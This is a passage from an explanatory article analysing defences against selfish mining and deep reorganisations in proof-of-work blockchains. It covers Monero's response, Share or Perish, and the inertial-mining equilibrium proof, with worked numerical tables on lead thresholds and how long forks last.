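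The deadlines stop applying once A's branch contains k × w = 48 blocks and workshares that are not on the main chain. Everyone then counts all blocks and workshares again, including late ones, which allows a divided network to reunite after about three blocks on average. A can therefore still win, but only by finding 48 blocks and workshares before the others do. For a miner with 33% of the mining power, tevador estimates the chance of this at less than 0.06%.

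| Reorganisations by a miner with 33% of the power | Ordinary rule | Share or Perish |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | About one an hour | About one in ten days |
| Ten blocks or more | Several a day | About one in three years |

The three-block figures come from a formula. For the deeper reorganisations under Share or Perish, tevador simulated an attacker that uses stubborn mining.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker grows. By the same calculation, a miner with 40% of the power would win the race to 48 between 2% and 3% of the time, and one with 48% would win it about 35% of the time. The proposal includes no results for miners this large, no calculation of the attacker's share of the rewards and no search for the attacker's best strategy. The simulation is good evidence that deep reorganisations would become rare against an attacker with 33% of the power, but it does not show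 that withholding blocks would be unprofitable.

Storing the workshares permanently would add only about 170 megabytes a year to Monero's blockchain. In the first proposal, tevador had ruled out designs of this kind because Monero's puzzle is slow to check, and checking 100 workshares would take 1.5 seconds. At that rate, checking 15 would take a little over 0.2 seconds. Miners could ignore the workshares in blocks more than 160 deep, so checking workshares would barely slow a computer joining the network.

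### What Monero has adopted

Three days after the 18-block reorganisation, Monero's developers met to discuss their options and spent most of the meeting on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a recent block that some authority declares final. The checkpoint operators would publish the block's hash through DNS, and participating nodes would refuse any branch that lacked the block. This limits the depth of a reorganisation even if the attacker has most of the mining power, which neither of tevador's rules can do. But the operators could then choose between branches, a decision that proof of work is supposed to leave to miners. Checkpoints also don't protect blocks newer than the latest checkpoint, so a miner with a two-block lead could still displace one of those.

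Monero's recent release notes show no move to any of these defences. *Monero 0.18.5.0 'Fluorine Fermi' released* (selsta, 2026) announced the May version of the main software, and *Monero 0.18.5.1 'Fluorine Fermi' released* (selsta, 2026) announced the July version. Together they highlight about forty changes, none of which concerns chain selection or checkpoints. The highlights are not a complete list, but they would probably include a new rule for choosing between branches.

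The developers were also preparing FCMP++/CARROT, a larger upgrade to Monero's privacy technology. In April 2026, monero.how reported that it was on schedule. Neither Publish or Perish nor Share or Perish has to wait for such an upgrade, because miners can change how they choose between valid branches without changing which blocks are valid.

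## How does a lead threshold work?

In Publish or Perish, miners fall back on a lead of k blocks when they disagree about which blocks were late. Inertial mining, which Mueller-Frank and colleagues propose, uses the lead as its main defence and needs no deadlines or weights. Miners stay on their branch until a rival branch is at least I blocks longer.

### The rule

At the start of each period, a miner knows which blocks are public, which block it was working on, and the latest value of the shared randomness. It then follows these steps:

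1. If the public blocks form a single chain, work on the last block.
2. If there is a fork and one chain is at least I blocks longer than the next longest, switch to the end of that chain.
3. Otherwise, stay with the current block. If exactly one public block names it as parent, move on to that child. This is called direct continuation.
4. If several public blocks name the current block as parent, use the shared randomness to pick one of these children, each with the same probability.
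5. Publish any new block at once.

The miner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches a block with no public children. If everyone follows the rule, no fork appears and miners need only steps 1 and 5, which are the same as in Bitcoin.

Where a miner works depends on both the public tree and, because of step 3, where it was working before. In the model, the honest miners still always agree on where to work, because they all start from the genesis block, see the same blocks at the same time and use the same random values.

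In the first version of the paper, miners chose at random among whole chains instead of among the children of one block, which matters when a miner publishes several blocks with the same parent. A miner also received its share of a single longest chain, and nothing if no such chain existed. In the latest version, a miner receives its average share over all the tied longest chains, so a miner with four of the ten blocks on one chain and two of the ten on another receives 30%. A plan to keep a fork going forever was worthless by definition under the earlier payoff, but has to be proved unprofitable under the later one.

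### Three attempts to use a secret branch

Suppose I is three and A has 30% of the mining power. G is the last block everybody agrees on. A's blocks on top of it are A1, A2 and so on, and the other miners' blocks are H1, H2 and so on.

All miners publish at the end of a period, without seeing what the others are publishing. Miner A can still respond to block H1 in the period in which it appears, because exactly one miner finds a block in each period. If A did not find one, it knows that another miner did and is about to publish it.

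**A hides one block, A1.** When the others find H1, A publishes A1 in the same period. G now has two children, so step 4 gives each an even chance. If A1 wins, everyone works on it and H1 becomes an orphan. If H1 wins, A can keep working on A1, but the others will not switch to A's branch until it is three blocks longer than theirs.

**A hides two blocks.** Under the ordinary rule, A could publish both when H1 appears and win by two blocks to one. Under inertial mining, a one-block lead is not enough for step 2. Miners are still at G, so they choose at random between its children, A1 and H1. A2 doesn't improve A1's chance of being chosen, but if miners choose A1, they continue to A2 and A keeps both blocks.

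**A waits too long.** This time A has three secret blocks when H1 appears, and it publishes none of them. The others move to H1 by direct continuation and then find H2. A now publishes all three blocks. Under the ordinary rule, A would win by three blocks to two. Under inertial mining, the others continue from H1 to H2 without any draw, because H2 is H1's only child. They ignore A's branch unless it gets three blocks ahead.

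A can always try to reach that lead. If it never gives up, its chance of ever gaining a further k blocks on the others is (α/(1 − α))^k, as in the gambler's calculation for the ordinary rule.

| A's move | Ordinary rule with a shared coin | Inertial mining, I = 3 | A's chance of a three-block lead if the others stay on their branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes one block when H1 appears | Even chance | Even chance | 7.9% |
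| Publishes two blocks when H1 appears | A wins | Even chance | 18.4% |
| Publishes three blocks when H2 appears | A wins | Ignored at first | 18.4% |

In the last case, waiting reduced A's chance of success from about 71% to 18%. If A had published its three blocks when H1 appeared, it would have had an even chance in the draw. If it had then lost the draw, it would still have had a 42.9% chance of reaching a lead of three, because it would have needed to mine only one more block than the others.

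These chances also show that a lead of three is not much of an obstacle to a miner with 30% of the power. If A has four secret blocks when H1 appears, it already leads by three and wins outright. Raising I by one multiplies A's chance of catching up by 3/7. With I = 10, a miner that loses the draw at one block each gets ten blocks ahead only about 0.02% of the time.

### What one withheld block is worth

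To test whether withholding is profitable, we can award 1 − α points to A for each of its blocks that stays on the chain and α points for each rival block it destroys. These weights follow from the fee method with a fee of α, since destroying a rival block saves A that block's fee.

Over T periods, A finds about αT blocks and the others find about (1 − α)T. If all the others' blocks join the chain, A's fees total α(1 − α)T. To cover them, its own blocks must average 1 − α points each, which is what an honest miner's blocks average. A deviation is therefore profitable only if A's blocks average more than 1 − α points, counting both the blocks it keeps and those it destroys.

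Suppose A finds a block on top of the public chain and hides it for one period. Assume for now that I is so large that A has practically no chance of reaching the required lead.

- With probability α, A also finds the next block. It publishes both before a rival exists, so the hidden block is worth 1 − α points, as it would have been from the start.
- With probability 1 − α, somebody else finds the next block. A publishes and has an even chance in the draw. If it wins, it keeps its block and destroys one, for 1 − α + α = 1 point. If it loses, it gets nothing. The average is half a point.

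Withholding therefore yields

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α)(α + 1/2).

An honest miner gets 1 − α points. Withholding the block multiplies this by α + 1/2, which is less than one for any minority miner, so withholding always loses points. With α = 0.3, a miner who withholds gets 0.56 points instead of 0.70.

A doesn't benefit from keeping both blocks hidden after it finds the second. Publishing them secures 1 − α points for the original block, which is more than half a point. If A keeps waiting, it eventually faces the same draw, where that block is worth only half a point on average.

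The same block is much more valuable under the ordinary rule with a shared coin. Suppose A hides it and publishes everything as soon as the others find a block. The analysis of Publish or Perish used this simple plan.

| A's mining power | Publish at once | Withhold under the ordinary rule | Withhold under inertial mining, very large I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.595 | 0.540 |
| 30% | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.560 |
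| 45% | 0.550 | 0.849 | 0.523 |
| 49% | 0.510 | 0.870 | 0.505 |

At 30%, inertial mining reduces the value of the withheld block by 0.195 points. Of this, 0.09 comes from secret pairs, which are no longer certain to destroy a public block. The other 0.105 comes from ties in which A loses the coin toss. Under the ordinary rule, A could still win after losing the toss by finding the next block on its own branch, which would then lead by two blocks to one.

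A threshold thus protects honest miners both before and after the draw. This also lets the draw itself stay fair, because an even chance of winning is too little to compensate a minority miner for risking its block, as long as A has no second way to win.

The penalty for withholding is (1 − α)(1/2 − α), which is 0.14 points when α is 30% but only about 0.005 when α is 49%. A's remaining chances of building a very long lead have to be worth less than this penalty, so the rule needs a larger I when the largest miner's share is close to one half.

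### Can extra blocks tilt the draw?

In step 4, every child of the current block has the same chance, whoever mined it. A could therefore prepare two children of G, A1 and B1. If A publishes both when H1 appears, one of A's blocks wins with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

*Blockchain Mining Games* excludes siblings on the grounds that nobody has a reason to mine the same level twice. A draw among siblings might give miners such a reason, so the argument no longer applies automatically.

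But a sibling takes as much work as any other block, and at most one can end up on the chain. With k siblings against H1, A's chance of winning is k/(k + 1), and a win is worth one point however many siblings A has published. At α = 0.3, two siblings earn 0.67 points on average, while publishing two blocks honestly earns 1.40. The second sibling adds 1/6 of a point, the third 1/12, and later ones even less.

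Even if A could influence the random value and be certain of winning the draw, this plan would earn it less than honest mining. The two siblings would yield only one point between them, while two honest blocks yield 2(1 − α), which is more than one for every minority miner.

The comparison changes slightly if A has a longer secret branch. If A1 already has a child, A2, adding B1 raises A's average only from 0.85 to 0.90 points, far less than the 0.70 that B1 would have earned if mined honestly. If A1 has two further blocks on top of it, adding B1 lowers A's average from 1.20 to 1.13. B1 competes with A1 as well as with H1, and if B1 wins, A loses the rest of its branch.

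A could instead place the extra block at the end of the branch, so that A1 has two children, A2 and B2. If each whole chain had the same chance, A1 would win with probability 2/3, because two of the three chains would contain it. For a long branch, A could gain more from this than it loses by using an extra block. At α = 0.3, with six secret blocks in a row against H1, A would gain 0.75 points from a spare last block and lose 0.70. Hiding the branch would still be worse than having published it. Choosing among children prevents this, because miners first draw between A1 and H1, with even odds, and only then between the blocks above A1. The latest proof uses the fact that no single block has more than a one-half chance of winning a contested draw.

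Siblings are more useful if miners compute the draw from the blocks themselves. *Enhancing Bitcoin Security and Performance with Strong Consistency via Collective Signing* (2016) describes a Bitcoin-like design that settles conflicts with a joint hash, as in the Bitcoin Cash proposal, and argues that improving on even odds is as hard as finding a new block.

That is a loss, but a miner with a spare sibling has already taken it. Once H1 is public, A can calculate who would win if it published A1 alone, B1 alone, or both. If the three results are independent and fair, A loses all three with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/12. It can therefore win almost 92% of the time, compared with 67% when it must publish without knowing the random value. With only one rival block to destroy, A still loses more than it gains by mining the second sibling. The higher chance of winning would matter more in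 a draw between long branches. The proof does not allow for it because it assumes that A cannot know the value in advance.

### Why a lead of one is not the ordinary rule

With I = 1, miners switch to any chain that is longer than all the others, as in Bitcoin. The rule differs from Bitcoin's when no chain is strictly longest.

Under the first-seen rule, miners leave a block they have adopted only for a strictly longer chain. Nakamoto described this rule in an exchange reproduced in the Nakamoto Institute's *Cryptography Mailing List*. Mueller-Frank and colleagues use a version of the ordinary rule in which miners instead make a shared random choice among the longest chains. Inertial mining with I = 1 combines parts of both rules.

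| What A does | First-seen rule | Longest chain with a shared coin | Inertial mining, I = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes A1 when H1 appears | Miners split by order of arrival | One toss for everyone | One toss for everyone |
| Publishes two secret blocks when H2 appears | Miners split by order of arrival | One toss for everyone | Miners continue to H2 |
| Draws level after H2 has reached everyone | Miners stay on H2 | One toss for everyone | Miners stay on H2 |
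| Publishes two secret blocks when H1 appears | Miners switch to A2 | Miners switch to A2 | Miners switch to A2 |

Inertial mining with I = 1 removes the late ties that lower the profit threshold under random tie-breaking. It also stops A from holding back a whole branch and matching the public one later. But two secret blocks still beat one public block, so ordinary selfish mining remains profitable for a miner with more than 25% of the mining power. With I = 2, A needs three secret blocks against one public block to win outright, and with I = 3 it needs four.

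### What the theorem states

Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that if every miner has less than half of the mining power, inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium for every sufficiently large I. If all the others follow the rule, no strategy in the game, including those that mine siblings, gives a miner an expected long-run share above α. The equilibrium is exact, so a miner can't gain even a small ε by deviating.

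The required lead, I, depends on the miners' mining powers, so the theorem does not provide one value that works for every possible minority miner. If miners adopted a lead of ten and the largest pool then grew from 30% to 49%, they could not tell from the theorem alone whether ten was still enough.

No lead threshold works against a miner with more than half of the mining power. If such a miner extends only its own blocks, its branch will eventually reach any required lead of I blocks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues show that this strategy gives it the whole chain in the long run whatever the other miners do, so changing the chain-selection rule cannot restore proportional shares.

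## Why does no deviation pay under a lead threshold, and how large must the lead be?

The theorem covers every strategy open to a minority miner, too many to check one by one, so Mueller-Frank and colleagues analyze blocks individually. They credit each of A's blocks for its own place on the chain and for any rival blocks it orphaned, and they show that no block's expected credit is higher than an honest block's, whatever A did beforehand.

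Comparing withholding with publishing at once already gave this result for a single hidden block and a very large I. The full proof must also cover long secret branches, where one early decision can destroy many blocks, and a finite I, which A sometimes reaches. As before, the honest miners act as one opponent with power 1 − α, called "the others".

### Every destroyed block has a counterpart

Under inertial mining, the height of the block the others are working on never decreases, because they only move to a child of that block or to a longer chain. This height rises by at least one in the next period whenever they find a block, or whenever A mines a block honestly, by extending the block they are working on and publishing at once. So no two honestly mined blocks have the same height.

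In the proof, a block counts as dishonestly mined if A did not publish it immediately or attached it to a different block from the one the others were working on.

The proof uses the longest public chain after T periods. If several chains tie, one is chosen at random, which matches the payoff's average over tied chains. If the others found a block H that is not on this chain, the chain still contains a block at H's height, because they published H and the longest chain must be at least as high. That block cannot be honestly mined, because H is, so A must have mined it dishonestly. Every destroyed block therefore has its own counterpart on the chain, which the paper calls its cousin.

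Sapirshtein and colleagues used a similar pairing to show that A's share under the ordinary rule is at most α/(1 − α). Pairing alone can't give a better limit, because it doesn't rule out that all of A's blocks survive and each destroys a rival block. The new proof adds an estimate of how often a dishonestly mined block fails to survive.

### Which block is the killer?

Attributing each loss to the cousin works for short secret branches but fails for long ones. Suppose I is 5 and A's secret branch is already 30 blocks longer than the public one. A's next block will almost certainly end up on the chain, and the others will probably reach its height before A has to publish. The block's expected credit is then close to one point, more than the 1 − α points of an honest block. A's luck came earlier, while it was building the lead, so the proof has to put some of the credit on an earlier block.

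It does this with a cut-off J, a whole number smaller than I. A dishonestly mined block is "initial" if its parent was honestly mined, so it starts a dishonest run. The killer of a destroyed block is the block's cousin if that cousin is at most J blocks higher than the initial block of its run. Otherwise the killer is that initial block.

For a block found in period t, let k_t be the number of destroyed blocks of which it is the killer. Let ℓ_t be 1 if A found the block and it is on the chain, and 0 otherwise. The block's impact is

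S_t = αk_t + (1 − α)ℓ_t.

Suppose A has 30% of the mining power, I is 2 and J is 1. A finds four blocks in secret, the other miners find H1, A finds a fifth, and the others find H2 and H3. A's branch is now exactly two blocks longer, so A publishes all of it and everybody switches to it.

| A's block | Its counterpart | Blocks of which it is the killer | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (initial) | H1 | H1 and H3 | 1.3 |
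| A2 | H2 | H2 | 1.0 |
| A3 | H3 | None | 0.7 |
| A4 | None | None | 0.7 |
| A5 | None | None | 0.7 |

The total is 4.4 points: 0.7 for each of five surviving blocks plus 0.3 for each of three destroyed ones. The cut-off changes only how these points are assigned to blocks. It leaves A3 with an honest block's score and attributes the destruction of H3 to A1. When A found A1, it had no lead, and a run long enough to destroy H3 was still unlikely.

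### Why one block at a time is enough

Impact is measured in the same points as the earlier comparison between withholding a block and publishing it at once, so a deviation is profitable only if A's blocks average more than 1 − α points each. A finds a block in a fraction α of periods, so to rule out profitable deviations, it would be enough to show that the expected impact per period never exceeds α(1 − α).

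What the paper proves is slightly weaker. Given everything A knows at the start of period t,

E[S_t | A's history] ≤ α(1 − α) + r_(T−t),

where the error terms r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on have a finite sum. They are needed because A may publish a secret branch just before period T, so that it counts as the longest chain although the others have not switched to it. For a miner with 25% of the power and J = 11, the errors add up to at most 27 points, however long the game lasts. Divided by a million periods, that is nothing.

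The inequality holds after every possible history, so the proof works for any strategy A uses. A single block barely changes a long-run share, which is a problem for arguments based on one-step deviations. The proof avoids this by adding up the contributions of infinitely many blocks in the accounts.

An honestly mined block is never a killer, so its impact is at most 1 − α. The same is true of a dishonestly mined block more than J blocks above its initial block, because any loss at that height counts against the initial block. The remaining case is dishonestly mined blocks at most J blocks above their initial block.

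### How a withheld block gets onto the chain

When A finds such a block, it is at most J + 1 blocks higher than the block the others are working on. The run started from an honestly mined block, and the others had already got at least that far. From there, it can end up on the longest chain in four ways:

- The others adopt it without a contest, by direct continuation. A has kept the block hidden for at least one period, so A must also find the next block. If the others find it, there is a fork. The probability is therefore at most α. No rival exists at that height, so the block destroys nothing there and scores at most 1 − α.
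- The others face a fork and draw between its branches. Every candidate has the same chance and there are at least two, so A's branch wins with probability at most 1/2. The block can then score a full point, 1 − α for surviving and α for the rival at its height.
- A's branch gets I blocks ahead and the others switch to it. The block again scores at most one point.
- The others have not adopted it by period T, but A's branch happens to be a longest chain at that moment. This is the case that produces the error terms.

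For the third case, the proof needs the chance that A ever gains a given number of blocks on the others. Let x be its chance of ever gaining one. Either A finds the next block, or the others do and A then has to gain two, so

x = α + (1 − α)x².

The solutions are 1 and ρ = α/(1 − α), and the second is the correct one for a minority miner. To gain k blocks, A has to gain one block k times, which happens with probability ρ^k. A's new block is at most J + 1 blocks ahead, so A still has to gain at least I − J − 1 more, which happens with probability at most ρ^(I−J−1).

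For the fourth case, let Z_n be the number of blocks A finds in the next n periods minus the number the others find. A's branch can be longest at period T only if the others have found at most J + 1 more blocks than A over those n periods, so r_n is the probability that Z_n ≥ −(J + 1). A minority miner finds fewer blocks than the others on average, so this probability shrinks exponentially as n grows.

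The bound of α for uncontested adoption fails when A hides A1, finds A2 on top of it, and immediately publishes both. A2 counts as dishonestly mined because the other miners were not working on A1, yet they are now certain to adopt A2. The theorem still holds, because A2 destroys nothing in this case and its impact is at most 1 − α.

The best combination for A is to be uncontested with probability α and to win half of the remaining cases in a draw. Together these contribute

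α(1 − α) + (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α)(α + 1/2),

which is also what a single hidden block is worth when I is enormous. It falls short of an honest block's score by (1 − α)(1/2 − α). Everything else A might gain has to fit into that gap.

### The cost of long secret runs

What remains is the blame that falls on initial blocks for losses more than J blocks above them. Take a destroyed block that is k blocks higher than the initial one. A must have found at least k more blocks to reach that height, so at least k periods have passed. At that point or later, A's branch must also have kept up with the others. Counting the initial block itself, this means that Z_n ≥ −1 for some n of at least k. The probability of that is

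q_k = P(Z_k ≥ −1) + P(Z_k ≥ 2)/ρ.

The first term covers the runs in which A is close enough after exactly k periods. The second is the chance that A is further behind at that moment and catches up later. (It looks odd because it uses a symmetry of the random walk. Being z blocks behind is ρ^(−z) times as likely as being z blocks ahead, which cancels most of the factor for catching up.)

At each height there is at most one honestly mined block to destroy, and each is worth α points. The expected blame is therefore at most

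r′_J = α(q_(J+1) + q_(J+2) + q_(J+3) + …).

This sum is finite and can be made as small as desired by raising J. A larger J has a price, because it allows A's block to be further ahead when A finds it, which weakens the bound on reaching a lead of I. The proof therefore chooses J first and then makes I larger still. It works whenever

r′_J + ρ^(I−J−1) ≤ (1 − α)(1/2 − α).

Here is how the terms add up for a miner with 25% of the power, with J = 11 and I = 16.

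| Contribution to a withheld block's expected impact | Upper bound | At α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted without a contest | α(1 − α) | 0.188 |
| Wins a draw | (1 − α)/2 | 0.375 |
| Adopted after a lead of I blocks | ρ^(I−J−1) | 0.012 |
| Losses more than J blocks higher | r′_J | 0.173 |
| Total | | 0.748 |
| An honest block | 1 − α | 0.750 |

With I = 15, no choice of J keeps the total below 0.75. At α = 1/2 the right side of the condition is zero, so no I is large enough.

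### From an average to a long-run share

The accounts bound the expected difference between the number of A's blocks on the chain and α times the chain's length. But A's payoff is a ratio, and a bound on the expected difference does not automatically imply one on the expected ratio.

A strategy for miner A, who has 40% of the power, might have two equally likely outcomes. In one, the chain grows by 0.6 blocks per period and A owns half of them, which is 0.06 blocks per period more than 40% of the chain. In the other, the chain grows by one block per period and A owns 32%, which is 0.08 blocks per period less than 40% of the chain. The average difference is slightly against A, so the accounts alone don't rule out the strategy, even though A's average share is 41%, more than its share of the power.

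Mueller-Frank and colleagues rule out such strategies with a "start from scratch" argument. If A can recognise the bad outcome as it develops, it can abandon its old branches, treat the block the others are working on as a new genesis block and try again. The failed attempts don't lower A's long-run share, because that share doesn't depend on any finite stretch at the beginning.

In general, suppose some strategy earns an average share above α. Then it gets a share above α with some positive probability p. A can keep recalculating this probability from what it has seen, and the probability tends to 1 if the attempt is succeeding and to 0 if it is failing. A restarts the strategy whenever the probability drops below p/2.

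Each attempt has at least a p/2 chance of never triggering a restart. Otherwise the initial chance of success would be below p, because an attempt that triggers a restart would have less than a p/2 chance of succeeding if A continued it. With p = 10%, for example, A needs at most about 19 attempts on average. Eventually one attempt continues forever and gives A a long-run share above α, so restarting makes a strategy that sometimes beats honest mining always beat it.

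The accounts do show that no strategy can beat α with certainty. The others' blocks all have different heights, so the longest chain grows by at least 1 − α blocks per period in the long run. If A's share eventually stayed above α in every run, the number of A's blocks in the chain would exceed α times the chain's length by an amount that grows in proportion to T, and the average excess over all runs would too. But the accounts limit that average to a fixed number of points, however large T is. By the restart argument, no strategy can beat α on average either.

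Mueller-Frank and colleagues expect similar results if miners discount future income, but restarting would then have a cost, so this step would need a different argument.

### How large a lead does the proof require?

Mueller-Frank and colleagues leave the calculation of I to future work, but conjecture that practical values are enough unless the largest miner's share of mining power is extremely close to one half. The figures below come from a new numerical calculation using their condition, not from the paper. For each mining power, the calculation tries every J and keeps the smallest I that satisfies the condition.

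| Power of the largest miner | A suitable J | Smallest I that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 8 |
| 25% | 12 | 16 |
| 30% | 28 | 34 |
| 33.3% | 52 | 59 |
| 40% | 223 | 238 |
| 45% | About 1,310 | About 1,350 |

At ten minutes per block, 238 blocks take nearly 40 hours to mine, and 1,350 take more than nine days. If miners really needed leads this large, the conjecture would look doubtful for a network with a 40% miner.

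But they are upper bounds, and probably very loose ones. J, the allowance for long secret runs, makes up nearly all of I. The chance q_k that A is still roughly level after k periods shrinks with each extra period by about 13% for a miner with 25%, but by only about 2% for one with 40% and 0.5% for one with 45%. As a result, q₁₂ is 10% for the miner with 25% and 57% for the miner with 40%.

That estimate leaves out inertial mining, the rule it is meant to test. It treats the others' blocks as destroyed whenever A has kept pace with them. Under inertial mining, once the others have found a rival block, A has to win a draw or get I blocks ahead. To destroy ten blocks without ever reaching that lead, A has to win ten separate draws at even odds or worse, and the proof does not account for how unlikely that is. The proof also treats every withheld block as though it were already J + 1 blocks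 ahead, which is true of very few.

A separate result suggests that the proof uses a larger lead than necessary for small miners. For a miner with 20%, the proof uses I = 8. Sapirshtein and colleagues computed a threshold of 23.21% for profitable deviation under the ordinary rule with private coin tosses, so it would be surprising if a miner with 20% could profit under inertial mining even with I = 1.

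### How small could the lead be?

One profitable deviation is enough to show that a value of I is too small. Suppose A has 40% of the mining power and I is 2. A hides its first block and keeps mining on it until the other miners find a competing block. If A has one or two blocks by then, it publishes them and abandons them if they lose the draw. If it has three or more, its branch is at least two blocks longer, so it can keep the branch hidden until its lead falls to two and then publish everything.

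Under the fee method, A gains 0.6 points for each of its own blocks that joins the chain and loses 0.4 points for each block from the other miners that joins.

| A's secret blocks when the first rival appears | Probability | A's average points |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 0.1 |
| Two | 24% | 0.4 |
| Three or more | 16% | 3.0 |

The last row is high because A ends up with five blocks on the chain on average and the others with none. The plan averages 0.636 points, compared with 0.6 for publishing the first block at once. A miner with 40% of the mining power who always follows the plan gets 41.1% of the chain, so a lead of two is too short for this miner.

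Applied to other miners, the same plan is profitable in these cases:

| A's mining power | Values of I at which the plan is profitable | I that the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 16 |
| 30% | 1 | 34 |
| 33.3% | 1 | 59 |
| 40% | 1 and 2 | 238 |
| 45% | 1, 2 and 3 | About 1,350 |

A cleverer plan than this one could rule out more values, so the smallest safe I for a miner with 40% of the mining power lies between 3 and 238. This plan gets worse quickly as I rises, because A has to build the whole lead before anyone else finds a block. For each extra block of lead, a 40% miner has only a 40% chance of finding the next block, and it risks all the blocks it has already hidden when it could have published them safely.

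### Finding the true minimum

A decision-process computation could narrow the range. The lengths of the two branches no longer determine what the others will do, so the state also has to record which of three situations A is in:

- The others have not found a block since the fork point. A can publish its secret blocks or wait.
- The others have just found their first rival block. A can publish one or more blocks and enter the draw, or stay out of it.
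- The others have settled on their own branch. A can keep mining, give up, or publish if it is I blocks ahead.

If A enters the draw with only its first block and wins, it returns to the first of these situations with one fewer secret block. This can be better for A than publishing the whole branch, but the simple plan above does not include this option.

The calculation only has to determine whether A can beat α, not find A's best share. It can use the test that Sapirshtein and colleagues devised for the ordinary rule, which forbids the honest moves one at a time and checks that A then makes a loss. One would start with I = 1 and raise I until the rule passes. For values that fail, the method of Bar-Zur and colleagues would show how much A gains, using about a tenth of the computation that repeated searching needs.

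A rough hand calculation, limited to short branches, suggests that a very small I could be enough. For a miner with 40% of the mining power and I = 3, the best use of a hidden first block is worth about 0.54 points, against 0.60 for publishing it. For a miner with 30% and I = 2, the figures are 0.56 and 0.70. In both cases, hiding is worth no more than it would be with an enormous I. If a full computation confirmed this, the conjecture about practical values would hold by a wide margin.

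It would still cover only strategies with one secret branch. Under inertial mining, A might use several branches or mine siblings to improve its odds in a draw, and nobody has shown that leaving these options out of the model doesn't affect A's best result. *Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols* (Keller, 2025) gives a reason for caution. Keller's software takes a short program describing how honest miners behave and derives the decision process from it. In the resulting model, A can withhold any of its blocks and temporarily ignore any block, including its own, so it can keep several forks going at once. This extra freedom made no difference for Bitcoin, but the best strategies used more than one fork for two versions of Ethereum's old proof-of-work rules and for GhostDAG, a design in which a block can have several parents.

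Because the software is general, it has to track the whole block tree, which takes many states. With a limit of 100,000 states, Keller could analyse Bitcoin with trees of up to 6 blocks, or 11 after merging equivalent states and giving up the extra forks. Models built specially for Bitcoin reached 239 and 283 blocks with the same number of states. A lead of 16 cannot occur in an 11-block tree, so testing the values that the proof requires would take a specialised model.

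A lead of two or three might just fit within the software's limit on tree size. Somebody would first have to add the shared draw, since Keller assumes that honest miners' behaviour depends only on the blocks and their order of arrival. When a tree reaches the size limit, the software forces A to mine honestly, which can only reduce A's earnings. Any profitable strategy the software found would therefore prove that the lead was too short. If it found none, there could still be a profitable strategy that needs a bigger tree.

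## What happens when the network delays or splits?

The proof for inertial mining assumes that exactly one miner finds a block in each period and that everyone sees it before the next period begins. Real networks do not meet these assumptions, so accidental forks occur.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues discuss two ways to relax these assumptions. The milder one divides time into very short periods in which each miner has a small independent chance of finding a block. Two miners can then succeed at once, but everybody sees both blocks while still mining on the parent block, so the shared draw settles the fork immediately. The second allows delays and outages, which are harder to handle because miners who receive one block early start mining on it before they hear of the other. Mueller-Frank and colleagues believe the spirit of their result would hold under both changes, but they don't prove it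 for either.

### Delay gives every miner a reason to deviate

Under the ordinary longest-chain rule, honest mining is no longer an exact equilibrium if the network has even a small delay. Sapirshtein and colleagues sketch a proof that a miner of any size can then earn more by deviating, so the share of mining power needed to profit from deviation falls to zero.

Their deviation hides nothing at first. Miner A mines honestly until an accidental fork leaves its own branch with k − 1 blocks and the others' branch with k. An honest miner would give up at this point. A instead keeps mining on its own branch until it has found two more blocks, which puts it ahead, or the others have found one. Its chance of success is about

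q = α² · exp(−(1 − α)d/T),

where d is the time a block takes to travel from the others to A plus the time a block takes to travel back, and T is the average time between blocks. This chance doesn't depend on k, but the number of blocks at stake does. With the fee at α, the attempt pays if (k + 1)q is greater than α, which is true for any miner once the fork is long enough.

The gain is tiny in practice. A miner with 30% of the power should use this plan from k = 3, and one with 10% should use it from k = 10. Suppose blocks take ten seconds to travel each way. The 30% miner reaches k = 3 only if it and the others find competing blocks within ten seconds twice in a row and the others then find the next block. That happens about once in 29,000 blocks, or every seven months, and the plan then gains the miner about 0.05 points. The 10% miner would need nine such coincidences in a row, which would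 take far longer than the age of the universe. Better plans may gain more, but Sapirshtein and colleagues do not determine the size of the best gain.

Delay also helps an attacker A in some ways and hurts it in others. Accidental forks waste some honest blocks, which helps A, but A hears of the others' blocks late, and the blocks it releases may arrive too late. A large miner can also earn more than α by mining honestly, because it never has to wait to hear of its own blocks. A deviation then has to beat this higher income.

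### The gain under a lead threshold

A lead threshold makes catching up much harder. With I = 6, A should give up once the others are six blocks ahead. To win from there, it would have to gain twelve blocks on them. If a miner with 30% of the mining power tries to find twelve blocks in a row and stops when the others find one, its chance of success is about one in two million. By the same calculation, the attempt is worthwhile only if the fork is already more than 560,000 blocks long, which is over ten years of Bitcoin mining. A can therefore still gain in theory, but even less than under the ordinary rule.

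A much more serious problem is that inertial mining keeps A on its branch even when nobody else is mining there. Suppose A has 30% of the power and finds a block just after the others found theirs, so that it alone works on its block. With I = 6, the fork lasts about 15 blocks on average. A finds four or five of them and has a 99% chance of losing them all. If it switches to the others' branch at once, it loses only its first block. A cannot see directly how the power is divided, but a rival branch that keeps growing faster is good evidence that most of the power is there. A self-interested miner would then leave early, so following the rule exactly is no longer its best response.

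### How long an accidental fork lasts

Under Bitcoin's first-seen rule, the next block usually ends a fork. A lead threshold can keep it open much longer.

If honest power splits evenly between the branches, settling the fork takes I² blocks on average, as it would with private coins, because the average square of the lead grows by one per block. With I = 6, that is 36 blocks, or six hours in Bitcoin. If 70% of the power is on one branch, that branch gains an average of 0.4 blocks on the other per block found, and the fork takes about 15 blocks to settle.

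| Division of mining power | I = 3 | I = 6 | I = 16 | I = 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 9 blocks | 36 | 256 | 1,156 |
| 60:40 | 8 | 25 | 80 | 170 |
| 70:30 | 6 | 15 | 40 | 85 |

The existing proof requires I = 16 if the largest miner has 25% of the mining power and I = 34 if it has 30%. With an even split, forks would last almost two days at I = 16 and eight days at I = 34. For a miner with 40%, the proof requires I = 238, and forks would last more than a year.

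Many recipients treat a payment as final once it is six blocks deep, and they would have to change that habit. In an even split with I = 6, both branches reach that depth after about two hours, but the fork lasts six hours on average. A buyer could therefore make two conflicting payments that both look final.

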